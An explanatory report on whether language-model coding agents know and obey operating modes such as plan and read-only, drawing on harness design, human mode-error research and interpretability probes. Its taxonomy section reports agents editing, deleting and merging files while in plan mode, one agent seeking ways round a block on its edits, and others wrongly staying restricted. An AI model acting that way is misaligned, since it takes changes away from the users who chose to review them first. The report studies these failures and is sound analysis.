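# Whether language model agents know and obey their operating mode

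## What an operating mode is

An operating mode is a state of a working session that determines which actions a software agent may take, and it lasts until someone changes it. These agents are programs built on large language models that write code, query databases and run commands on a person's behalf. Their makers include modes with names like "plan", "read-only", "ask" or "manual", so that a person can let an agent look around a project without letting it alter anything. The modes are useful only if the agent follows the one it is in, and sometimes it doesn't.

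### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot open a file or run a command. *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, an introductory explainer from Florida Atlantic University, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that assembles the text the model reads, carries out the actions called for in the model's output, and can block them. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes memory, sandboxes, permission boundaries and the execution loop in this layer. Anthropic makes the same distinction for its coding agent, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model.

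Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for an action such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

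Each Codex request is stateless, meaning that the model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness resends the history every time. The context is all the text the model can read when it produces its next output, and the context window limits its size. When the window fills up, harnesses replace older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. Picking "read-only" from a menu therefore doesn't change the model itself. The mode reaches the model, if at all, as text in the context or as a shorter list of tools.

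Some texts in the context have more authority than others. Codex labels each item with a role, and the roles rank from system through developer and user down to assistant, the model's own earlier output. The system prompt contains the operator's instructions, comes at the start of the context, and is meant to outrank what follows. A harness can also insert short instructions later, called reminders, such as one telling the model that plan mode is active. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent whose harness puts reminders immediately before the next call to the model and gives them the user role. Claude Code also wraps its reminders inside user messages or, on some models, sends them as separate system messages. A message labeled as the user's may therefore contain text the user didn't write.

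### What counts as a mode

An operating mode changes what an agent may do and stays in force until something ends it. *Agent mode and Plan mode*, the data company Snowflake's documentation for its desktop agent, describes two examples. In agent mode, the agent may write files, use the full command line and run any database statement. In plan mode, it may read files, run harmless commands such as `git log`, and run queries that only retrieve data. The plan mode restrictions apply until the session switches back to agent mode, whatever the user asks for in the meantime.

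Plan-only and read-only modes both forbid changes, but a plan-only mode also requires the agent to produce a plan. An ask-before-acting mode is looser because it allows changes once the user approves them. In Claude Code's manual mode, according to Anthropic, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. "May do" in the definition therefore has to cover what the agent may do without asking, as well as what it may do at all. Codex has separate settings for approval prompts and for the sandbox, which limits what commands can touch. According to OpenAI, a user can turn off the prompts under any sandbox setting, so a session can be read-only and never-ask at the same time.

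A code freeze is also an operating mode, though no menu lists it. A team declares that nobody may change the code or the live systems until a release is out. The freeze counts as a mode because it restricts actions and stays in force until someone lifts it. An agent may see it only as one sentence typed into the conversation.

Tasks, personas and one-off instructions resemble modes but are not modes. A task ends when the work is done, whereas a mode such as read-only can stay in force across several tasks. A persona or a style of answering can last as long as a mode, but it governs tone and format, so an agent told to write formally may still edit the same files as before. A one-off instruction such as "don't run the tests this time" restricts what the agent may do only on that occasion, though it would be a small mode if it applied until the user lifted it.

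The instruction "be careful with the database" is not an operating mode under this definition. It presumably applies for the whole session, which meets one half of the definition, but it doesn't clearly change what the agent may do. Suppose the agent is about to delete three duplicate rows. It could delete them before the instruction, and perhaps it still can afterwards, if it does so carefully. One reader would want a backup first, another would want the agent to ask, and nobody could show that either was wrong, because the instruction is about how to act. "Run only queries that retrieve data until I tell you otherwise" does meet the definition, since it forbids the deletion until the user lifts the restriction.

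The line between a mode and an instruction like "be careful" is not arbitrary, even though real modes have vague edges too. OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)*, an early 2026 revision of the text that sets up plan mode in Codex, allows tests and builds that write to caches as long as they don't change files under version control. Its rule of thumb for doubtful cases is to avoid any action that amounts to "doing the work" rather than planning it. Snowflake's plan mode forbids builds, and a model could not work out from the name "plan mode" which rule applies. But both modes have a large core of settled cases. For example, both forbid editing a source file. "Be careful" has little or no such core, so an experimenter who wanted to count violations of it would first have to invent the rule.

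### An example session

The following session is invented.

1. A user opens a session on the billing code of an online shop and picks "read-only" from a menu. The harness stores that value and adds a message to the context: the agent may read files and run queries, but may not change anything until the mode changes.
2. The user asks why some invoices leave out orders.
3. The agent lists the project's files.
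4. It searches for the code that gathers a month's orders and finds it in `invoices.py`.
5. It reads the file. Line 88 keeps orders dated `< month_end`, and `month_end` is the last day of the month, so orders placed on that day drop out.
6. It runs a query that only retrieves data and finds 41 orders without an invoice, all of them from the last day of some month.
7. It reports the cause, adds that changing `<` to `<=` on line 88 would fix it, and stops.
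8. The user replies "good, carry on". Nobody has touched the menu.
9. The model produces its next output. This could be a tool call to edit line 88. It could also be a search for the same mistake elsewhere, a written proposal for the fix, or a question to the user about leaving read-only mode.
10. If the model asked for the edit, the harness either refuses it or changes the file.

The mode at step 9 is the same as at step 1. The session is awkward because "good, carry on" could equally mean more investigation or the repair, and the repair is one character long. Under the Codex plan prompt the answer would be clear, because the user's intent, tone or imperative phrasing can't change the mode, and the agent must treat a request to execute as a request to plan the execution. In other circumstances, nearly the same words do permit edits. Snowflake gives "keep going" as a way to resume a half-finished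 build from an approved plan. The agent is right to start writing files again in that case, because the session returned to agent mode when the build began.

### Three records of the mode

By step 8 the mode exists in three places. The harness stores the value the user chose from the menu. The context contains text about the mode that the harness wrote at step 1. The user has a belief about the mode, which began with that choice and which an on-screen label may keep current. Claude Code, for instance, shows the active mode in a status bar.

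The stored setting and the text in the model's context can differ, sometimes by design. When a user changes the approval mode in the middle of a Codex session, the harness appends a new message about permissions and keeps the old one, because leaving the beginning of the context unchanged lets the server reuse earlier computation. The stored value is now the new mode, but the context contains two contradictory statements, and the model has to follow the later one. In OpenDev, the command for switching modes sets a flag that the harness reads only when the user's next query arrives, so until then the setting has changed but the context has not.

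Sometimes the cause is a bug. In *Mode dropdown shows Agent but assistant is stuck in Plan/Ask mode*, a report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user selected agent mode and asked the assistant to implement a plan. The assistant refused, repeating that plan mode was active and that it must not make edits. A reply called this a known "desync" between the mode on the screen and the instructions that the model receives. The model is hard to fault, since it followed the only record of the mode it could read. One suggested workaround was to correct the context by hand, by typing "You are in Agent mode" into the prompt.

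The user's belief can also differ from the other two records. At step 8 the user may have forgotten the menu setting and expect a repaired file. With a code freeze, the harness often has no setting to store, so there are at most two records. If the team announced the freeze in a meeting and nobody typed it into the session, the only record is the user's belief, and the agent has no way to follow it.

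When records of the mode disagree, the stored value is usually the best candidate for the actual mode, since the harness acts on it. For a mode that someone set up in conversation, the best candidate is the last instruction from a person entitled to give it.

### Four questions

Asking whether an agent knows and obeys its mode runs together four questions that can have different answers:

1. Is the mode stated in the context when the model produces its next output?
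2. Can the model report the mode?
3. Does the mode govern the next action?
4. If it does not, does anything stop the action?

The harness determines whether the context states the mode, and anyone with a log of what the harness sent can check. Users normally have no such log, so their complaints are hard to interpret. In *Agent mode thinks its still in plan mode*, another Cursor user clicked the button that builds from a plan and saw the interface switch to agent mode. The model's visible reasoning still placed it in planning mode, and it produced documents, sometimes dozens, when the user wanted code. The plan-mode text may still have been in force in the context, or the harness may have updated the text and the model misjudged the mode. *Agent doesn't realize what mode it's on*, from January 2026, describes the opposite problem, an agent that tried to change code in ask and plan modes.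 That user began ending every prompt with the name of the current mode. Doing so would help whether the mode was missing from the context or was there but given too little weight by the model, so its success would not show which problem had occurred.

Researchers can test whether the model can report the mode by asking it in the middle of a session, which they call a recall probe. A correct answer at step 9 would show that the information is available to the model, but not what the model will do next.

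A mode governs an action only if it influences what the agent does. In the example session, the agent respects read-only mode at every step from 3 to 6, but this is no evidence of influence, because finding a bug consists of reading and the agent would have taken the same steps with no mode at all. Step 9 is the only point where the mode forbids something the agent otherwise has good reason to do, and a test of obedience needs moments of that kind. Panos, a user, reports one in *Opus 4.6 writing code in plan mode*, about an earlier Anthropic model working in Cursor. The support worker who replied, judging from experience and not from an experiment, attributed the problem to the long conversation before the switch to plan mode, which made the agent more likely to drift back into its ordinary behavior.

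The last question concerns step 10, and its answer does not depend on what the model knows. Products differ and change over time. Ronacher (2025) could find nothing behind Claude Code's plan mode except an inserted prompt, but according to Anthropic's documentation from late 2026, edits are blocked until the user approves the plan, except in some sessions that can bypass permissions. A refusal can also affect the answers to the other questions. In OpenDev, when a user-defined check blocks a tool call, the harness returns the reason to the agent, so a model that had lost track of its mode can learn of it from one failed call. Agents sometimes try a denied tool again anyway, and Bui built a reminder into OpenDev for those cases.

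## Mode errors in people, machines and agents

A mode error is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one. For example, an agent makes a mode error if it edits `invoices.py` in a read-only session, when the same edit would be fine after the user switched to agent mode. People made such errors with text editors, cruise controls and autopilots long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary for describing what agents do comes from research on those errors.

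### Slips of action

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, the psychologist Donald Norman (1981) studied roughly 1,000 recorded incidents to work out why people make slips, which are actions they did not intend. In his theory, an intention activates stored patterns for the parts of an action, and each part runs when the circumstances match its trigger closely enough. A slip can therefore start in the intention, in the activation of the parts or in their triggering.

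Norman classifies mode errors as errors in forming an intention. The person misjudges the situation, forms an intention that suits the situation they think they are in, and carries it out correctly. The name comes from text editors that have one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In an experimental editor Norman mentions, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" and typed it correctly, but in command mode, destroyed the whole manuscript and then the usual means of undoing the damage.

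Two other slips on Norman's list can look like mode errors. In a capture error, a familiar habit takes over from the intended action. Norman borrows William James's example of an absent-minded person who goes to the bedroom to dress for dinner and ends up in bed. In a loss of activation, the person forgets the intention but carries on with the steps, like the informant who stared into a refrigerator, wondering why. Neither person has to be wrong about the situation. An agent that edits a file in plan mode might have misjudged the mode, fallen back on what it usually does, or forgotten the restriction, and the log would show the same edit in each case. Norman allows his categories to overlap. He lists starting a car that is already running as a repeated step, but adds that it could also count as a mode error.

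Norman's *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983) used this psychology to advise designers, assuming that many features of existing systems encourage slips. For mode errors, it recommends better feedback. According to a later compilation, *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, Norman's rule is that the state of the system should be clearly available to the user, ideally in an unambiguous form.

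Interface designers disagreed about what a mode is. Larry Tesler, who worked on early word processors at Xerox, defined it as a state of the interface that lasts for a while, belongs to no particular object, and only determines how the system interprets the operator's input. Jef Raskin, who argued for interfaces without modes, called an interface modal for a given gesture if its response depends on its current state and the user is not attending to that state. Caps Lock is always a mode under Tesler's definition, but under Raskin's it is a mode only while the typist isn't thinking about it, which is also when it causes mistakes.

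Raskin, in *Modes*, calls modes "a significant source of errors". He preferred what he called quasimodes, which last only as long as the user keeps doing something, such as holding down Shift. The Cursor user who ended every prompt with the name of the current mode did something similar, since each statement applied to one message and nobody had to remember it.

### Pilots and autopilots

A simple text editor changes mode only when the user does something, but an autopilot may also change mode by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude. For this reason, Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, found the older concept of mode error too narrow for the cockpit. They added mode awareness, a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what an automated system does. A pilot without it may give the wrong command or fail to step in when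 the aircraft starts doing something unwanted.

Sarter and Woods give the example of the 1990 crash at Bangalore. The aircraft was in a mode called open descent, in which the engines idle and the automation ignores preprogrammed altitude limits. A pilot could enter this mode by pulling the altitude knob or, in some circumstances, the speed knob. The aircraft would also enter it if the pilot selected a lower altitude while within 200 feet of the previous target. Sarter and Woods believe this indirect route contributed to the crash, because a pilot who did not expect a mode change had little reason to check for one. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact.

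Sarter and Woods also had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission, with events that tested their understanding of the automation. During an aborted takeoff, 65% of the pilots did not realize that the autothrottle was controlling engine thrust, so they did not disengage it. In the debriefing, 15% of these pilots could describe the active settings, but they had not used that knowledge during the takeoff. Sarter and Woods call such knowledge inert. Only four of the 20 pilots managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those four attributed this to trying to follow standard procedures, not to understanding what the automation was doing.

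Some pilots in this study could state the mode settings afterwards but had not acted on them, and one acted correctly without understanding them. The sample was small and the mission was full of traps, so the percentages don't measure how often pilots lose track of a mode on ordinary flights.

Researchers, including Asaf Degani and two colleagues, have also documented mode errors on actual flights. In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) argue that everyday devices have the same design faults, and they give an example from Degani's own driving. In slow traffic on a rainy night, Degani set his cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten about the cruise control. On the exit ramp he released the pedal, expecting the car to keep slowing down. When his speed fell just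 below 40, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an empty intersection.

Andre and Degani say that to predict what a machine will do next, a user needs an accurate model of its states and transitions, a way to sense the events that trigger those transitions, and a record of its current state. They add that the display should supply the record so that the user doesn't have to remember anything. The car did not provide this record. Its switches looked the same whether the cruise control was merely on or was waiting to resume 40, so even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have told from the controls what would happen.

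### The Strasbourg crash

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board (Commission of Investigation, *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile*, 1993). The leading explanation for the crash is a mode error.

The autopilot could control a descent in two ways. In flight path angle mode, the pilot chose the angle of descent in degrees. In vertical speed mode, the pilot chose the rate of descent in feet per minute. Both modes used the same knob and display window, and a push button switched between them. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111*, an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33". The window showed the rate in hundreds of feet per minute.

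The captain had briefed a descent of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute. At a ground speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 820 feet per minute, and Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* gives a similar figure of 800. The aircraft was therefore descending about four times too fast. According to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, it hit the mountain at 2,620 feet some 45 seconds after leaving 5,000 feet, at a point where it should have been at about 4,300 feet.

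The Aviation Safety Network writes that the crew entered "-3.3" in vertical speed mode. According to the FAA's description, the window would have shown "-33" in that mode, so the missing decimal point was a clue, and a label near the number also showed the active mode.

This explanation remains unproven because the Commission of Investigation could not establish with any certainty why the aircraft descended so steeply. The Commission thought it "quite probable" that the crew had misunderstood the vertical mode or set the wrong target value, and "very improbable" that the control unit had malfunctioned. It also thought that the design of the controls had contributed. In its chapter on cockpit design, it criticized small mode displays made up of letters and numbers, which a pilot must look at directly and decode, because a crew can misread the state of the automation at a glance. The two pilots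 had only 162 and 61 hours on the A320, and the Commission saw a probable link between this inexperience and their failure to notice how far off the descent was.

If the leading explanation is right, the cockpit displayed the active mode, but the crew would have named the wrong one if asked. They also got no ground proximity warning, because Air Inter had not installed the system on its A320s. After the accident, the display was changed to show a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300", which is much harder to confuse with an angle.

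### What carries over to agents

In a cockpit, the pilot operates the machine, and the mode is a state of the machine. In an agent session, the model is in both positions. It is like the pilot because it issues tool calls to a harness whose mode it can misjudge. To the user, it is like the autopilot because the effect of an instruction depends on the mode, which fits Tesler's definition well. Under the Codex plan prompt, for example, a request to execute counts as a request for a plan. A user who forgets that the session is in read-only mode and types "good, carry on" is also making a mode error. The user and the model can therefore be wrong about the same setting at the same time.

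Woods and colleagues, in *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, regard a mode error as a breakdown of the human-machine system. It requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a machine that treats the same input differently in different modes. Likewise, when an agent edits a file in plan mode, the harness needs checking as much as the model does.

Andre and Degani's demand that users should not have to rely on memory also applies to language models, and more strictly than to drivers. Degani could in principle have remembered setting the cruise control, but a model's only record is its context.

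Agents are harder to correct than pilots because a mode error may give them no sign that anything is wrong. When a pilot sets the dial in the wrong mode, the aircraft descends at the wrong rate and the instruments show it. An agent's edit changes the file in the same way in every mode, so it looks successful unless the harness refuses it.

Norman's term "slip" is also hard to apply to agents, because identifying a slip requires knowing what the person intended. Norman could collect people's own reports of their intentions right after the event. A model's visible reasoning, or its later explanation when asked, is weaker evidence of what produced a tool call. It is safer to identify an agent's mode error from the action and the mode in force, and to leave open whether any intention was behind it.

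### Mode errors in agent failure taxonomies

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy of 14 types of failure, built from records of systems in which several language model agents share a task. It groups them into faults in the design of the system, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the result. None of the 14 is specifically about operating modes, and the way they are sorted below does not come from the paper.

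Two of the types can include mode errors. "Disobey task specification" covers violations of the constraints on a task. Breaking a standing limit on actions, such as "change nothing until I say so", is a mode error, but writing the program in the wrong language is not. "Disobey role specification" applies when an agent departs from its assigned role. A reviewer agent that may only read the code makes a mode error if it starts rewriting the code, but not if it just writes its review in the wrong tone.

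Other types can lead to a mode error. "Loss of conversation history" can remove the statement of the mode, "information withholding" can keep it from another agent, and "fail to ask for clarification" can leave an ambiguous go-ahead unresolved. "Reasoning-action mismatch" would include an agent that concludes it must not edit and then edits. Most of the remaining types, such as step repetition, task derailment and incorrect verification, are not mode errors, because the behavior would be wrong in any mode.

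The taxonomy is reasonable for finding out why teams of agents fail at tasks. But its category "disobey task specification" combines mode errors with every other kind of broken constraint, so a count of those failures does not give a rate of mode errors. An agent can also make a mode error and still complete its task perfectly.

### Six kinds of mode error

The classification below, which is this report's own, sorts mode errors by what happened to the information about the mode. The distinction between misjudging and forgetting the mode comes from Norman, and the idea that knowledge can be present but unused comes from Sarter and Woods.

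| Kind of error | What the acting agent's context contains | What the model would report if asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never stated | Nothing about the mode | A guess |
| Lost | An earlier statement has gone, or is still there but the model fails to retrieve it | The wrong mode, or none |
| Out of date | A statement of an earlier mode | The earlier mode |
| Change misread | The correct mode, and a message that the model misinterprets | The wrong mode, with the message as the reason |
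| Not passed on | The main agent's context states the mode, but the helper's does not | The main agent would be right, the helper would guess |
| Known and broken | The correct mode | The correct mode |

Public bug reports illustrate several of these. A bug report can show that an error happened, but not how often. Most of the reports below date from September 2025 to March 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones involved.

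When nobody has told the agent its mode, as with the code freeze announced in a meeting, someone has to put the rule into the context. Until then, rewording the rule or training the model to follow rules better would not help.

A mode is lost when the context stated it but the model can no longer report it. Compaction may have removed the text, or the text may be so far back that the model fails to use it. A possible example is Pineiro's report, *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, implemented a feature while he was still planning it. Cursor's staff called this a known issue and advised starting a new chat for plan mode, because the restriction was more reliable at the start of a session. They later reported a fix. Their advice suggests that the restriction became less reliable as the conversation grew, but they gave no measurements, and an agent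 that could still report its mode correctly might have made the same edit.

The model can matter too. In *Plan mode allows editing files still*, a Cursor user reported that Gemini 3 Pro often changed several files before showing a plan. The user had the same problem with Gemini 3 Flash, but found that switching to another model reliably avoided it. Cursor's staff described it as a bug on their side that affected models differently. A harness may phrase or place its mode text differently for different models, so the comparison doesn't show whether the Gemini models or the harness caused the edits. Either way, the harness let the edits through, at least in those sessions.

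An out-of-date mode is one that has changed without the context being updated to match. The Cursor "desync" between the menu and the model's instructions is the clearest example. The tool list can also be correct while the instructions are written for a different list. Arithmomaniac, a user of GitHub's command-line agent Copilot CLI, reported that entering plan mode cut the available tools from about 47 to 4, but the system prompt still referred to database tables that the model no longer had a tool to query.

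Misread changes are prominent in the Cursor reports. In several, the agent proposes a plan, the user comments on it, and the agent treats the comment as permission to start. In *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing*, the user wrote "let's use it", meaning that the agent should update the plan, but the agent carried it out. In *Plan mode triggers code changes*, the user's request called for a change to the plan, but the agent changed the code. A human colleague might also have misread the ambiguous "let's use it", but a plain correction to a plan is harder to mistake for approval.

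Matveenko twice saw the agent in Cursor's command-line version try to act on corrections to a plan right away. The attempt failed, evidently because something was blocking the edits, but the agent kept looking for ways to edit the files instead of returning to planning. It may have treated the refusal as a technical obstacle to get around. A refusal that gives plan mode as the reason, as OpenDev's harness can provide for blocked calls, would be harder to misread in this way.

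In *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, Cursor moved from plan mode to agent mode, carried out a half-finished plan, deleted files and created almost 50 new ones. The user saw no message that could have been misread. The user then asked the agent to analyze what had happened and attached its analysis to the report. Such an analysis is weak evidence about the cause, since the agent may not have access to the harness's record of the switch.

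A helper agent may also not know the mode. Some agents can hand part of a task to another agent, which works in its own context. Suppose the agent in the billing session delegates the date problem and tells the helper only to "find and fix the comparison in `invoices.py`". The helper edits line 88, as instructed. The main agent made the error when it delegated the task without passing on the mode. Asking it which mode it is in would not reveal the error, because it would answer correctly. Sarter and Woods describe a related problem in cockpits, where a system's state is harder to track when several people can operate it without each other's consent.

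In the last kind, the model can report the mode correctly but violates it anyway. Norman would not call this a mode error, since nobody has misjudged the situation, but it belongs in the classification because the action is the same and an observer often can't tell the difference. One Cursor user reported, in *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed*, that the agent violated plan mode again after an explicit warning. Because of the warning, the rule was probably in the context. To show that the model could state the rule when it acted, someone would have had to ask it then.

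### Classifying a real case

A Copilot CLI report shows how much information it takes to classify a case. GitHub (2026) announced plan mode as a way to make the agent analyze a request, ask questions and plan before writing any code. In issue 1543 on the project's GitHub tracker, a user in plan mode asked the agent to check whether an application's logs were reaching a log-storage system, to analyze the code, and to "tell me what needs to be done". The agent found a real bug, a background task the program never started. It then edited the source file without asking, and the change reached the main branch before the user noticed.

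The user asked for information, so it isn't obvious that the agent mistook the request for a change of mode, although it might have read "what needs to be done" as an invitation to act. The mode text might have been missing from the context, or it might have been present but had too little influence once the agent found something to fix. The user says the agent left plan mode silently. If the harness had switched modes, the new mode permitted the edit, and the user's belief about the mode was out of date. The log of what the harness sent would rule out some of these explanations, and a recall probe just before the edit would have ruled out others.

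The user said the repair was technically correct. It was still a mode error, because the user had chosen plan mode to decide on changes before the agent made them.

### The opposite error

An agent can also keep acting as if it were restricted after the user has lifted the restriction. *Improved Plan Mode* (September 2025), a changelog entry for Conductor, a Mac app for running coding agents, lists a fix after which Claude "no longer thinks it's still in plan mode when it's not". The entry doesn't give the cause. As with the Cursor user who got documents instead of code, either the context was out of date or the model misread the change.

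Writing another plan after the user has approved one and wants the code is as much a mode error as a forbidden edit, because it would be right in plan mode. It usually does less damage, and users notice it quickly because the work they asked for doesn't appear. A forbidden edit may go unnoticed for much longer, especially if it works. Preventing one error can also make the other more likely. A harness that repeats "you are in plan mode" more often may prevent some forbidden edits, but each repetition stays in the context after the user switches to agent mode, leaving the model more out-of-date text to disregard.

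## What it means for a model to know its mode

A model can know its mode in three senses. It may state the mode correctly when asked, which is all that a recall probe tests. A researcher may be able to read the mode from the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. Or the activations that encode the mode may affect what the model does, so that changing them would, for example, make it propose an edit in writing instead of making the edit. A user who picks "read-only" is relying on this third sense.

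Each of these can be true without the next. Most of the evidence is about rules much simpler than an operating mode, such as an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read.

### No stored mode

The harness stores the mode as a value, but the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, write the probability of an agent's next output as

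P(next output | system prompt, user messages, earlier outputs, tool results),

where the bar means "given". Nothing in this expression stands for the mode. The model therefore has to work out its mode from the context each time, and it can be right for one tool call and wrong for the next.

The most direct evidence of the mode in a model's context is the mode text at the start of the session, though a later announcement may have replaced it. The list of available tools is a weaker clue. Copilot CLI's list was much shorter in plan mode, which was a strong hint that something had changed. But Snowflake's plan mode still allows harmless commands, so its list could look much the same in both modes.

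A refused tool call shows that something blocked the action, but the cause could be an ordinary file permission rather than the mode. The agent's earlier actions are also in the context, so after forty edits the text looks like a session in which editing is allowed, whatever mode was last announced.

### Reading a rule from activations

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each of its layers it computes a long list of numbers for every token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from those numbers. If the probe is linear, its prediction depends on a weighted sum, and the weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. (This kind of probe has nothing to do with a recall probe.)

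Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, trained probes to predict, before a model had written any of its answer, whether it would follow an instruction. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random case where the model followed the instruction above a random case where it didn't, so 0.5 is guessing. The probes scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks with familiar kinds of instruction, but were close to guessing on new kinds of instruction. The direction they found in the model's internal state also tracked the phrasing of the prompt. These results make it doubtful that the probes found a general signal of obedience that would also cover operating modes.

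Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, looked for a general signal of success across nine tasks, such as writing a sentence with a set number of words or a text in a formal style. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. For each task they trained a specialist probe to tell successful answers from failed ones, and they trained one general probe on all the tasks. Averaged over tasks, layers and positions in the text, the specialists were right 71% to 76% of the time, depending on the model, and the general probe 63% to 72%. Removing the information used by the general probe barely affected most of the specialists, which is better evidence against a shared signal than the modest gap in accuracy.

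Rocchetti and Ferrara's probes stayed near 50% until the answer began, then rose to between 85% and 95%. This seems to contradict Heo and colleagues, whose probes worked before the answer began, but the data may explain part of the difference. Rocchetti and Ferrara built their datasets from existing texts and texts generated by language models. If the model under study didn't write an answer itself, its activations before the answer could not have indicated whether that answer would succeed.

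A model's output may also contain information that a probe can't find inside the model. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to track the order of a few objects through a series of shuffles. Some models gave the correct final order, which determines whether the shuffles amount to an odd or even number of swaps. Yet in some of these models, a linear probe could not detect at any layer whether the number was odd or even, though a more complex probe might have.

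Something similar could happen with a mode. An agent that is only reading files has no use for the mode, and may not compute it until someone asks. It could then answer correctly by looking back at the mode text, but the answer would not show whether its activations represented the mode before the question.

### Changing the activations

As Li and colleagues point out, a successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test whether the model uses it by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes.

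Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, did this for individual instructions. They gave a model the same request with and without an instruction, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged over N requests:

v = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ are the activations at the last token of request i, with and without the instruction. The researchers then added a multiple of v to the activations at one layer while the model answered a new request, a technique called steering. Increasing the multiple of one brevity vector shortened a movie plot from 324 words to 23.

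The models were Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Mistral 7B. When the prompt contained no format instruction, answers followed the format rules by accident about 10% of the time without steering, and about 30% of the time with it. When the prompt included the instruction, compliance was between 60% and 90% without steering, and steering noticeably improved it in two of the four models.

The runs without instruction text are probably a case of the third sense without the first. The activations influenced the answer, but the rule appeared nowhere in the context. Stolfo and colleagues didn't ask the model which rule it was following, and it would have had little basis for an answer.

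Stolfo and colleagues found that a vector built from instructions not to use a certain word made that word more likely, so they built a vector for including the word and subtracted it. Read-only mode is also a prohibition, so a vector built from its text might make editing more likely, though this is a guess from an experiment about words.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a readable state that does not control behavior. Eight models received conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt that asked for JSON and a user message that asked for plain prose. Each model followed either instruction at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When the instructions conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 8B to 96% for the most compliant model.

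In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of two conflicting instructions the model would follow with 97% accuracy. A classifier that saw only the type of conflict, the style of the wording and where each instruction was placed reached 80%, so the activations contained information beyond these features. Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried steering the model on four of the conflicts. Without steering, 13.2% of the coherent answers followed the system prompt. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this to only 15.6%. Steering along the average of four other directions, one for each conflict, raised it to 53.0%, although two of the eight arrangements they tested stayed near zero.

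So the direction that best predicted behavior worked poorly for changing it. Similarly, a monitor could accurately detect "plan mode" from an agent's activations without identifying what determines whether the agent plans or edits.

### From format rules to modes

None of these results shows that a model represents an operating mode. A mode applies to actions across many turns, may be irrelevant to most of them, and can change partway through, whereas a format rule applies to the answer the model is about to write, and any reader can check it from that answer. The models were also much smaller than those used in commercial agents. Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to rules about meaning or safety.

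Liang and colleagues studied agents over several turns, recording activations from Qwen3 14B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 8B at the end of each user message. The tasks included math, coding and simulated customer service. In failed episodes, the change in activations from one turn to the next was more likely to reverse the previous change. This may help predict which tasks will fail, but an agent can fail at a task while obeying its mode, and the researchers did not try to read a mode from the activations.

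A convincing test would keep the user's request the same, vary the mode, and apply a probe just before the tool call. The probe would have to work on new wordings of the mode text, or else it might only be detecting the word "plan". It would also have to identify the current mode after a switch, when the context names both modes. Finally, steering the model along the probe's direction would have to turn edits into proposals, or the reverse.

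### Only the latest switch counts

Once a session has switched modes several times, knowing the current mode is a state-tracking problem. The model has to work out the mode from a series of changes, of which only the latest matters.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, reduced this problem to a single bit. Their sequences contain three instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" (w) stores the digit, "ignore" (i) leaves the stored digit alone, and "read" (r) must be followed by the digit most recently written. In the sequence

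w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0

the last digit has to be 0, because the only write stored 0. For an agent, a write would be a mode switch, a read would be a moment when it has to choose an action, and an ignore would be any text that mentions a mode without changing it.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on sequences of 512 symbols. Transformers use attention, which gives each earlier token a weight. Two layers are enough in principle to solve the task, but the trained transformers, including one with six layers and 19 million parameters, made occasional errors both when writes were unusually rare and when they were unusually common. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a memory forward from each token to the next, made no errors in any of 100 runs, with a twentieth of the training.

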